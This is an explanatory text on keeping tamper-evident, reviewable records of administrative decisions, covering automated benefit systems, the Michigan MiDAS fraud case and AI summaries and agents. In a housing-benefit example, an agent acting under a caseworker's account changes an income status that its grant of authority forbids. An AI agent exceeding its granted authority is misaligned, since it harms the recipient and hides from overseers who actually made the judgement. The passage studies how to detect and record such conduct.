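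A chain is also slow to check, because the auditor has to work through all the later entries to confirm that one entry belongs to it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has a fourth entry, for sending the notice. The office hashes each of the four entries, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two values into a single root. To prove that B's approval, the third entry, is in the log, the office gives the auditor that entry, the hash of the fourth entry, and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root that the audit office received.

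Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't see anyone else's entries.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a tree for public logs of website security certificates and notes that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a later state of the log still contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order. For a log that has grown to 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. The audit office could therefore ask each morning for a proof that yesterday's log is still part of today's.

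Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not prevent a dishonest operator from keeping two versions of the log and showing one to the audit office and the other to a court. Each version will pass every test, so the audit office and the court can detect the deception only by comparing the roots of their versions.

### Timestamps that last for decades

An authority can also have an independent service confirm that a record existed at a given time. The authority sends the service a hash of the record, and the service returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The service never receives the notice or the income figure. If the authority sends the root of a Merkle tree, one timestamp covers every document in the tree.

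Some signed records have to last for 30 years or more, but the certificates behind a timestamp's signature expire, and methods that are secure today may become weak. The internet standard *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) specifies two procedures for renewing timestamps before that happens. Which one is needed depends on what is about to fail.

If the signature method is weakening or the service's certificate is about to expire, the archive hashes the old timestamp and obtains a new one for it, without needing the documents. If the hash function used to build the tree is weakening, a new timestamp isn't enough, because a forger might soon be able to produce a different notice with the same hash. The archive then has to retrieve all the documents, hash them and the old timestamps with a stronger function, and have the result timestamped. For an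 authority with millions of files this is a large job, and it has to finish before the old function fails.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has turned this approach into a technical guideline, TR-03125, known as TR-ESOR. It is a recommendation, mainly for public authorities, and covers both signed and unsigned documents. TR-ESOR describes software that sits between the authority's systems and its archive without replacing either. One component, ArchiSig, creates and renews the archive timestamps (BSI 2018). BSI's *Guideline for long-term evidence preservation of digital signatures or electronic data* (2024), which accompanies version 1.3, is an introduction for authorities and businesses.

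The BSI also warns that a reader verifying an old timestamp may need to know whether the service's certificate was valid at the time, and that no rule fixes how long that information stays online. An authority should ask about this before it chooses a service, and save the information while it is still available.

### Why an intact log can still mislead

All these methods protect only what someone has put into the log. If A and B settle the income question in a chat that neither of them saves, every inclusion proof and every timestamp will still be valid. Numbered entries would reveal that someone had removed number 17, but they would not reveal a step that nobody recorded, because it was never given a number.

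A hash protects false entries as well as true ones. If A writes "payslip checked" on 2 March without having seen one, the hash will still prove decades later that A's words are unchanged. A timestamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain moment. If A enters 2 March as the date of a phone call and the log receives the entry on 20 March, the timestamp confirms that the entry existed by 20 March, but not that the call took place on 2 March.

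Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that an auditor can't establish that nothing is missing from a record written only by the party under audit. The result is about AI agents, but it also applies to human steps. The auditor needs a second record from someone that party doesn't control. In the housing-benefit case, the tax office may have logged the query for the recipient's income, and the phone company may have a record of the call to the employer.

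The recipient can hold such a record too. In the system that Laurie and colleagues describe, anyone who submits a certificate gets a signed receipt and can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply it, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly. A benefits office could issue the same kind of receipt for every document that a recipient uploads. The recipient could then prove that a payslip reached the office even if the file no longer contained it, which the Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair often could not do. Receipts only help with material from outside, so internal notes would be as hard to check as before.

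### What recording does to the people recorded

A detailed record of each step also documents each official's work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47% reported that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

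The responses overall were more favourable than these comments. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive, mentioning better compliance and more careful work. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the recording. The researchers used an online platform to recruit participants with software experience. The participants came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had no more than five years' experience. They were not a sample of caseworkers, so the proportions may be quite different in a benefits office.

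To make work recordable, an organisation has to break it into units that a computer can track, and people then adapt their work to those units. Chappidi and colleagues call this process accountability capture. If the system logs whether B opened the register's report, B may start opening it for two seconds before every approval, which would make the log look better without B knowing any more than before.

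Officials can also adapt what they write. Chappidi and colleagues write that people may adjust the timing of entries, choose flattering categories, avoid activities that leave a record, or falsify entries. They mostly present these as risks rather than findings, but one respondent described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log with nightly hashes would show this, because both rounds of changes would leave entries, but it would not show that an official wrote every reason with a future court case in mind, or phoned a colleague because a chat would end up in the file.

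An office can reduce these effects by limiting who sees the records and for what purpose. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for worker surveillance. The housing-benefit office could give its auditors access to the approval times and forbid managers to rank staff by them. But a manager who may not look at the times can't notice that B approved 40 notices in ten minutes. As a compromise, the office could let managers look only after an error or a complaint.

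Recording less also helps. Data protection law in many countries allows records to hold only what a specific purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose lasts. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations tend to collect widely at first and narrow the scope later, which fits badly with these limits. For an approval, it is useful to know which documents B opened, but recording every mouse movement would add a lot of data about B and very little about the decision.

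The German judges saw this problem in their own work. The Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“ says that an authority giving a court online access to its files must not log the access in a way that reveals how the judges work, such as when they opened the file, how long they spent on it, what they searched for or which documents they studied closely. Judges have a special claim to independence that B lacks, and B's superior is entitled to supervise B. Still, the same data would reveal as much about B's working habits as about a judge's.

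The event records of the three steps explain the decision, so the office should keep them as long as the notice. It can usually delete technical log lines about logins and screen changes much earlier. Merkle trees make this easier because deleting one document doesn't affect the proofs for the others, as Gondrom and colleagues point out. But the hash of the deleted document remains, so someone could guess a short entry such as "income 2,200" and test whether the hash matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that value together with the entry.

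## Recording a decision made without a person

When the housing-benefit system cuts a recipient's benefit to 410 euros overnight, nobody fills in the "reason" field that caseworker A would have completed. Officials decided months earlier, for every recipient at once, that the register's figure counts as regular income. The office therefore needs records of how the system came about as well as a record of each case that identifies the version of the system that produced the result.

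### Records from commissioning to investigation

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that an organisation should work out stage by stage what to record, so that outsiders can review a single decision as well as the whole process. They call this property reviewability and derive it from English administrative law. English judges mostly ask whether officials considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and made the decision themselves, rather than whether the decision was right. A court can ask similar questions about software by looking at the factors its designers selected, the data that went in and the results that came out, and for most of these questions it doesn't need to understand how a model works inside.

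The framework has four stages, each with several steps. The last column of the table applies them to the housing benefit.

| Stage | Steps | Records for the housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Purpose of the system, legal mandate, likely harm to recipients, contract with the software firm |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Translation of the law into rules, choice of register field, test results |
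| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Deployment decision, record of each case, notice, any demand for repayment |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors checked and found, what the office released and to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues had machine learning in mind. A fixed formula has no training data, so the second row has the translation of the law instead.

Much research on accountable software tries to explain the model, but Cobbe and colleagues argue that mistakes often originate outside the model, for instance in a system's purpose or its designers' assumptions. Records of these are often missing because nobody thought to keep them.

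Under the framework, an organisation need only record information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its likely readers. It must also record what actually happened when the system was used, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual. For example, the manual may prescribe a fresh register query every night, but one night the query may have failed and the system may have used last week's copy.

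Procurement belongs in the framework because a supplier may hold information that the authority needs. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how a system had calculated rent subsidies because an outside firm owned the system and protected its intellectual property. A right to inspect the rules and logs has to be in the contract from the start.

### Before the first case

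The office first files its mandate, which is the provision or ordinance that allows software to decide this matter alone. It then needs a document that sets the law beside the rules in the software. An invented extract could look like this:

| Legal term | Rule in the software | Judgement behind the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regular monthly income | Register field "income", latest month | The register does not separate one-off payments, so the system counts them |
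| 30% of income above 1,500 euros | 0.30 × (income − 1,500), if income is above 1,500 | None |
| Monthly benefit | 620 minus the reduction, but never below zero | None |

The entire mistake is in the first row, so that row should also record the names of the officials who chose the rule, the date and their reason.

Tests can expose such a mistake only if someone works out the expected results independently of the software. A tester who takes 2,200 euros from the register, applies the formula by hand and gets 410 has tested the arithmetic and nothing else. Caseworkers should instead start from payslips:

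| Test case | Correct benefit | System's result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pay of 1,500 euros | 620 | 620 |
| Regular pay of 2,200 euros | 410 | 410 |
| Regular pay of 3,600 euros | 0 | 0 |
| Regular pay of 1,700 euros plus a one-off 500 | 560 | 410 |

The fourth case fails. The office can change the rule, send cases with a sudden rise in income to an official, or accept the error and say so. The record should include the failed test and whichever response the office chooses.

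The deployment decision brings these documents together. It should state which version goes into use and when, which tests that version passed or failed, and which cases the system must hand to a person. It should also name an official as owner, who must approve changes and receive error reports from staff. Who answers for a faulty rule is a separate matter. Every later version needs its own decision, even if it changes only the threshold of 1,500 euros. A new decision is also needed if the tax office changes what its income field contains, even though the system's own code does not change.

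### What to store for each case

The record of one automated case can be short. These entries are invented, for a notice that the system issued in the early hours of 3 March:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input value | Income: 2,200 euros |
| Source | Tax register, field "income", February, entry version 1 |
| Time of retrieval | 3 March, 02:14 |
| Rule version | 3.2, in use since 1 January |
| Parameters | 620 euros; 1,500 euros; 30% |
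| Intermediate results | Excess 700 euros; reduction 210 euros |
| Output | 410 euros a month |
| Notice | Full text as sent, 3 March, 02:20 |
| Exceptions | None; version 3.2 has no check for sudden rises in income |

The entry on exceptions needs its second half. "None" alone could mean that the system looked for unusual income and found nothing.

Cobbe and colleagues left the format of such records to later work. Several authors proposed formats in 2026. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) presents the Decision Event Schema, a machine-readable template with one record per decision. Its six groups of fields cover the inputs, the decision logic, the connections to other systems, the quality of the data and result, any human intervention, and time and integrity. Each input has a value, a source and a version, and each rule has a version.

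The group on connections to other systems is the most unusual, and Solozobov found no earlier proposal that treated it as a separate requirement. For the housing benefit, this group would record which version of the tax register's interface the system used, what data the system expected, and what it was supposed to do if the query failed. After a change like the one in the Danish salary codes, this record could help an investigator find the affected decisions, provided the tax office gave its interface a new version number.

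The template also requires the system to seal each record with a hash and to put any later information in a separate record linked to the first. If the recipient's payslip arrives in April, the office adds it as a linked record and leaves the March entry unchanged.

However, an authority shouldn't adopt the template unchanged. The only compulsory fields are the template version, the decision's number and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, a sequence number, the hash chain and the level of detail. These ten fields don't include the inputs or the rule version. At the lowest of three levels of detail, a valid record could therefore show that a housing-benefit decision came to 410 euros at 02:14, but nobody could recalculate the amount from it. Solozobov designed this level for systems that make decisions at very high speed, so a benefits office has little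 reason to use it for a decision that cuts someone's income.

The office also has to add a field for the time at which the system retrieved each input, because the template has none. The template recommends storing a hash in place of personal data. A hash can confirm that a figure someone produces is the original one, but the formula can't run on a hash, so the office must also keep the figure of 2,200 euros somewhere with restricted access.

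Solozobov compared the template with more than 25 existing formats and found none with the same coverage. The comparison used Solozobov's own criteria. The assessment of whether the template would work at scale relies on published benchmarks rather than use in an authority.

Brandes also wants each decision to be understandable from one record and the items it cites, whereas a review under the 2021 framework usually gathers information from several stages. One of Brandes's synthetic records concerns a fixed rule that marks a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as material if the trial had already begun to enrol patients. The record states that the result depends on the registered start date being correct. The housing-benefit record could likewise state that the result depends on the register's figure containing only regular pay. Software can add that sentence to every record automatically,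 and it would show a reader which assumption to check.

*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, makes a rare comparison between a decision record and an ordinary log, using six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact. An auditor could answer all six from the decision record but only two from the log, which listed what the system had admitted or rejected. The questions were the paper's own, and two of them concern alternatives that the logged system never had, so the gap is weak evidence about other systems. An auditor can also check from the decision record alone that the system selected the best-ranked permitted option. This check would reveal a mismatch between the ranking and the choice, but not a ranking based on wrong data.

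### Replaying the 410 euros

In September, a judge wants to know whether the system calculated the benefit correctly. The office loads rule version 3.2 and enters the stored income and parameters:

620 − 0.30 × (2,200 − 1,500) = 620 − 210 = 410.

The replay matches the notice, so the system applied the approved rule correctly and the judge can turn to the input. The record shows that the figure came from the tax register at 02:14 on 3 March. Comparing that entry with the recipient's February payslip reveals the bonus. Without the source and time, the judge would know only that the calculation used a figure of 2,200 euros.

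Now assume that the tax office corrected the entry to 1,700 euros in June and the benefits office kept no snapshot, meaning no copy of the value as it stood in March. The replay has to fetch the income again:

620 − 0.30 × (1,700 − 1,500) = 620 − 60 = 560.

This contradicts the notice, but a careful reviewer might work backwards from the reduction. A reduction of 210 euros is 30% of 700, so the income must have been 700 euros above the threshold of 1,500, or 2,200 euros. But an income of 1,700 euros and an outdated threshold of 1,000 would also produce 410 euros. If the office hasn't stored the parameters either, the reviewer can't tell whether the register was wrong or the office had installed an old version of the rule. An error in the register may affect only people with bonuses, while an old version of the rule would affect nearly everyone.

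The tax office may be able to help if its register keeps a history. The history must contain both the month an income belongs to and the dates between which the register showed that income.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, writes that even a complete record captures only the information the system received, not everything it should have received. The record may contain enough data to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether the decision was appropriate.

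### Which systems can repeat their results

The housing-benefit formula is the easiest case. Other kinds of software need more storage, and some can't reproduce a result reliably.

| System | Exact replay? | Conditions | What else to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Original inputs, rule version and parameters | Source and retrieval time of each input |
| Trained statistical model | Usually | Same model, data preparation, software versions and cut-off value; no learning during use | Score, test results, legal reasons |
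| Language model | Often not | Frozen model, identical text and settings, no random choice, same computing environment | Complete input and output, facts found, legal reasons |

A trained statistical model derives its weights from past cases. For example, a model might estimate how likely it is that a benefit recipient's income is regular. It gives the recipient a score of 0.78, and the system accepts any score above 0.75 without asking an official. Solozobov points out that the score can be reproduced from the same input if the organisation keeps the weights and the programs that prepare the data. This doesn't hold if the model keeps learning during use, if the data preparation involves chance, or if the database can't return old values.

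A successful replay would return 0.78 again, but that score isn't a reason the recipient could contest. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that administrative law requires an explanation in terms of the legal rule and the relevant facts, which is different from a mathematical account of the model. The recipient could contest a reason such as "The register shows the same amount for six months", and the office should store that reason with the score and the cut-off value.

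Language models are harder to replay because they normally choose each piece of text partly at random. An office that runs the model itself can turn off the randomness and keep the model unchanged, but small rounding differences between runs can still change a word and then the rest of the answer. If an outside provider runs the model, it may replace or withdraw the version that made the decision. The office therefore has to keep the complete original output, along with all the instructions, documents and settings used to produce it.

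It can also run the case many times. If 60 of 100 runs produce a benefit of 410 euros and 40 produce 560, the recipient learns that the result depended partly on chance. That is a strong reason to have an official decide the case again, even though it doesn't reconstruct the original run.

Olsen and colleagues object to holding software to stricter standards than officials, because nobody can replay an official's thinking either and the law requires only adequate reasons. They propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an authority may use software only if a caseworker can't immediately tell its decisions from human ones. The argument is fair for the wording of reasons, but a language model can write a convincing reason that had no influence on the result, and a caseworker who reads only the text would not notice.

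A safer design gives the language model a narrower task. It could extract two figures from the payslip, such as regular pay of 1,700 and a bonus of 500, and a fixed rule would calculate the benefit from them. The office would store the payslip and both figures as inputs. It could then repeat the calculation exactly, and anyone could check the figures against the payslip.

### MiDAS: thousands of fraud findings without staff

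From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and impose penalties, sometimes without any staff involvement. The 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits people had claimed. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the system divided them equally among the 13 weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have earned money in every week. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice listing earnings of $733.45 for every week from April to June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

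When MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the person a questionnaire. If they didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it made a finding of fraud by default. It did the same if they explained the claim by ticking "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no means of determining intent. A replay would have confirmed these findings, because the system followed its rules. The error was in how the law had been translated into those rules, which treated a missing reply or the ticked answer as proof of intent.

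According to the commissioning records, a contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". In an impact assessment, reviewers might have asked whether the staff had good reasons for their reluctance.

People accused of fraud received two notices with the same title and form number, and neither notice mentioned the other. In the first, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In the second, it said that the person had intentionally misled it, but not why it believed so. People who had chosen electronic post got an email asking them to check their account, with no hint that it concerned fraud. The agency also kept sending letters to addresses after earlier post had come back from them.

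MiDAS logged each stage of a case under either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the system had acted. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee opened the file, and about four hours later the system, logged as "batch", moved it from pending adjudication to closed. Even so, one agency employee testified to seeing no evidence of automatic adjudication, and another swore to having adjudicated the claims personally. An employee's name in the log would also have proved little, because staff applied the same decision trees as the software.

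The agency later reviewed its own findings. It overturned 93% of a first group of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) described these as cases handled solely by computer. In a second group, which had some staff involvement, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 cases reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By the end of the review, the agency had overturned about 44,000 of more than 62,000 findings, or 70%, and the state was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017).

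A finding could be reversed for lack of evidence even if the person had been dishonest. In the second group, 72% of the reversals happened because the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor no longer allowed, and had no weekly figures to replace the averages. The gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure the value of human involvement, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

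The agency has given conflicting figures for how many findings were automatic. In the federal litigation, it estimated that about 14.8% potentially were. In a statement in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), it attributed 40,195 of 62,784 reviewed cases (64%) to the computer. Different definitions may explain the gap, since a person could carry out some stages of a case and the system the rest. An authority can avoid this dispute by recording for every case which steps the software took and whether anyone examined the result before it was sent.

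In the state courts, the lead plaintiff was Grant Bauserman, from whom the agency had demanded $19,910. Bauserman protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it declared its findings void and then returned the money. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the potential class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the court's seven justices held that people could claim damages from the state for the alleged violation of their right to due process. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by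 Court of Claims* (2024)).

The federal case went less well for the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process. But it refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because only some people had received notices, the wage formula had harmed only some people, and the level of human input varied from case to case. In June 2023 an appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The appeals court left open whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional, because no earlier ruling had clearly prohibited them in such circumstances. Claims against two of the private contractors were still pending then.

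## Recording the use of AI summaries, drafts and agents

MiDAS sometimes found people guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Generative AI, software that writes new text on request, is usually harder to see in a case file, because an official still makes the decision but relies on text the software wrote.

Suppose the housing-benefit recipient anticipates the problem and, in February, uploads a 14-page document containing a letter, a lease and, on page 11, a payslip that shows regular pay of 1,700 euros and a one-off bonus of 500. An AI assistant in the e-file system then summarises the case for caseworker A: "Income 2,200 euros (tax register). Recipient has sent documents on rent and employment." The summary is accurate but doesn't mention the bonus. A drafts the notice from the summary, team leader B approves the notice, and the benefit falls to 410 euros.

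Unlike in the original example, the file contains the payslip. A judge who finds it in September may assume that A read it and rejected it, although no official opened page 11. The judge can learn otherwise from the file only if it records that A worked from a summary and what material the software used to write that summary.

### Where generated text comes from

Austria's federal e-file system, ELAK, has had AI assistants since the end of 2025. According to *Der ELAK wird intelligent* (2026), a brochure from the federal computing centre (BRZ), officials can ask the assistants questions about a file, a shared team workspace and the help pages. The assistants also summarise whole files to suit the reader's role, so a caseworker gets facts, deadlines, legal bases and figures. BRZ runs the AI inside ELAK's own secure network.

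The operator says the system can analyse 50 files at once and process 1,000 pages a minute. An official who needed two minutes a page would take more than 33 hours to check the pages it processes in one minute. In June 2026 the roll-out to the first customers was still at the planning stage, so there is little experience with it. The brochure gives no error rates and doesn't describe what ELAK records about each answer.

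In British social work, AI transcription tools already write part of the record. They record conversations and turn them into official documents, such as case notes or assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the results in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, while others said they saved two or three minutes now and then. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the campaign group CARE, cites the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use such tools.

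At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, said staff must edit every AI note and take ownership of it before they copy it into the case system. Managers also check that the notes are personal to the family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". This editing and checking probably improves the notes, but it also removes the visible signs of which sentences came from the software. A later reader can find out only if the council has kept the first version.

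These tools are likely to spread. On 20 November 2026 the British government published non-statutory guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026). The accompanying press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), recommends AI for transcribing and summarising case notes and for searching long case histories. It reports that in a Swindon pilot, the time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5.

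The US tax authority, the IRS, wants to use an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. Bracken (2026) reported on the pilot on 13 November in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns, and the IRS compares these with other data to find likely fraud or identity theft. Jim Clifford, the official in charge, wants the agent to then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee who is ready to decide. Clifford said that people would always make the judgements, and gave no date for deployment.

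### How the record goes wrong

The missing payslip is the simplest kind of error. Kerry Thornhill describes a similar one in Contestability's research note on the IRS pilot, *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). In this invented case, a taxpayer sends a lease, a utility bill and an employer's letter to prove a change of address. The summary reads "address documents provided", and the employee decides the reply did not settle the matter. The taxpayer can't tell which pages the employee saw. Thornhill notes that the news report leaves open whether employees will receive the original pages, and whether the IRS will keep the summary and the version of the tool.

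Omissions can also follow a pattern. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports a study in which Google's model Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems, compared with men's, when summarising case notes. A caseworker who checks one summary at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because each summary may read well by itself.

Invented text does more damage once it is in the file. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports that researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute heard of an AI summary that wrongly recorded a person as having expressed suicidal thoughts. If a care plan repeated that statement and a court report then cited both the summary and the plan, a judge would see three documents that agree, although all three rely on the same invented statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI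 scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes similar errors that the patient body Healthwatch England found in health records.

The recording could settle what the person said, but some of the tools delete it within 30 days by default. If the housing-benefit office had interviewed the recipient on 1 February with such a tool, the recording would have been gone by 3 March, the day the notice arrived. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, whose warning Hilborne reports, sees a risk that a parent in a care case can't prove they didn't say something attributed to them, and also that a parent who did say it can safely deny it.

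The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, they could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes. Without the recording, a social worker accused of such an error can't show whether the tool made it.

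An agent can cause a third kind of error by changing entries. If the housing-benefit office lets an agent use A's account and the agent marks the income as "regular", the event log will show that A did so, even though A never made that judgement, which is central to the dispute.

### What to keep about a summary or draft

An assistant that answers questions about long files often works in two stages. A search program first splits the documents into passages and selects those that seem to fit the question. The language model then receives only these passages and writes the answer. The office therefore has to record both the documents it supplied and the passages the search retrieved. For the summary that A used, the record could contain these invented entries:

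| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Documents supplied | Register's report, version 1; recipient's upload of 20 February, 14 pages |
| Passages retrieved | Register's report; upload, pages 1–10 and 12–14 |
| Instruction | "Summarise income, rent and deadlines for the caseworker", template version 4 |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, search settings, 2 March, 09:52 |
| Output | Full text of the summary |
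| Human edits | None |
| Use | A drafted version 1 of the notice from it |

The second row explains the mistake. The payslip was a photograph, the search program found no readable text on page 11, and the page never reached the model. If the record had listed only the documents supplied, it would have suggested that the model had the payslip and ignored it. The difference matters for other recipients too:

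| What the record shows | Where the payslip got lost | Other cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip not supplied | Filing of the upload | Uploads that arrived the same way |
| Supplied but not retrieved | Text recognition or search | Cases with photographed documents |
| Retrieved but missing from the output | Model or instruction | Cases with the same model and template |
| In the output but missing after editing | A's editing | A's other cases |

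The instruction belongs in the record because it may itself contain a decision. If the officials who wrote the template had asked for "income according to the tax register", nothing in the instruction would have called for a payslip, and those officials would have caused the omission. The exact model version matters because a provider can change the model without changing its name.

For a draft, the office should keep both the software's original text and the version that B approved. Comparing the two shows what A changed. If A changed nothing, the comparison shows that the software wrote every word, but the office needs other evidence to establish whether A examined the text.

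To help catch invented sentences, each factual statement in an AI note should also cite its source, such as a page or a minute of the recording. A statement without a source would then stand out before anyone repeated it. Later officials should cite that source instead of the note. This works only while the source exists, so the recording should be kept at least until the time for an objection has passed. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, affected families and regulators to agree on a standard for family cases that also takes account of data protection and storage costs.

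### What to keep about an agent

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to search a file or change a field. Suppose the housing-benefit office builds cases as the IRS plans to. The agent's log for 2 March might contain:

| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Search the case file for "income" | Register's report found |
| 09:51 | Query the tax register | 2,200 euros |
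| 09:53 | Change "income status" from "unverified" to "regular" | Accepted |
| 09:54 | Create a draft notice | Version 1, 410 euros |

The log is complete, but it doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to make the change at 09:53. Establishing that requires a separate account for the agent and a written grant of authority. The grant should state which official the agent acts for, who granted the authority, what the agent may do and when the authority ends. Here it might read: "Acts for A; may read the file and the register and create drafts; may not change the income status; valid until 30 June; granted by the head of department."

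A reader needs that text to see that the agent exceeded its authority and that the system allowed it to. Otherwise, the reader would know only that the change was technically possible. The delegation relation in the W3C's PROV-DM model can link the agent to A in the record, but the agent can't be held accountable, so the office must still name a person who can be.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, studied how far public descriptions of agents cover such matters. They examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded certain functions in each document as clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. The table applies seven of these functions to the change at 09:53.

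| Function | Question about the change at 09:53 | Clearly present, of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What could the agent read and change? | 40 |
| Trace | What did it do, and in what order? | 37 |
| Authority | Was it allowed to change the income status? | 17 |
| Checkpoint | Could someone have stopped it before the change took effect? | 6 |
| Independent check | Did anyone test the result against other evidence? | 4 |
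| Recovery | How can the office undo the change and its effects? | 2 |
| Challenge | How can the recipient contest it? | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces are more useful for debugging than for answerability. A developer can follow the agent's steps to learn why it failed, but the recipient cannot find or contest the step that affected them. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action an identifier that the affected person can quote. The notice could include an identifier for the change of income status, so that the recipient can challenge the change without seeing the whole log.

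The numbers come from documents, and many of the systems may have controls that their documents leave out. A research paper about a coding agent, for example, has little reason to explain an appeal procedure. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and only one person coded them. The result is still useful to an authority buying an agent, which can expect the supplier to provide a good trace but will probably have to ask for the rest.

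A check listed in the row on independent checks may not be independent. If the office has a second AI system review the draft notice using the same summary, that system will find that 410 euros follows correctly from 2,200 and approve the draft, even if 2,200 is wrong. Shi and DiFranzo note that a human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has the same blind spot. A useful check would start from the recipient's original 14 pages.

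### Keeping everything or only what mattered

An office that shortens its files by keeping only the material that influenced a decision can lose the evidence of what an AI summary left out. The decision in the payslip example was wrong because the payslip had no influence on it. The list of retrieved passages is valuable because it shows that the page was missing, so the office has to keep the list before anyone knows of a gap.

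Keeping everything also has drawbacks, because a full log can contain passwords, other people's data and every question an official asked. Shi and DiFranzo warn that such logs can widen surveillance without helping anyone correct a mistake. An agent that searches 50 files to answer one question would leave traces of 49 other people's cases in the recipient's file.

The office can avoid much of the volume by referring to sources instead of copying them. The 14-page upload is already in the e-file, so the record of the summary needs only the upload's document number, version and hash. The office has to store a copy only if the source may change or disappear, as with a register entry or a web page.

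Deciding which questions to keep is harder. Nobody will later need the answer to a question about how to attach a document. But if A asks "Is there any sign of a bonus?" and the assistant replies "No", the office should keep the exchange, even if A never copies the reply into a document, because it shows that A considered a bonus and why A dropped the idea. A rule that covered only copied text would miss it. Austria's pending amendment would require authorities to store whole chatbot conversations with applicants, but A's questions to the assistant are a different kind of exchange, so the office needs its own rule for them.

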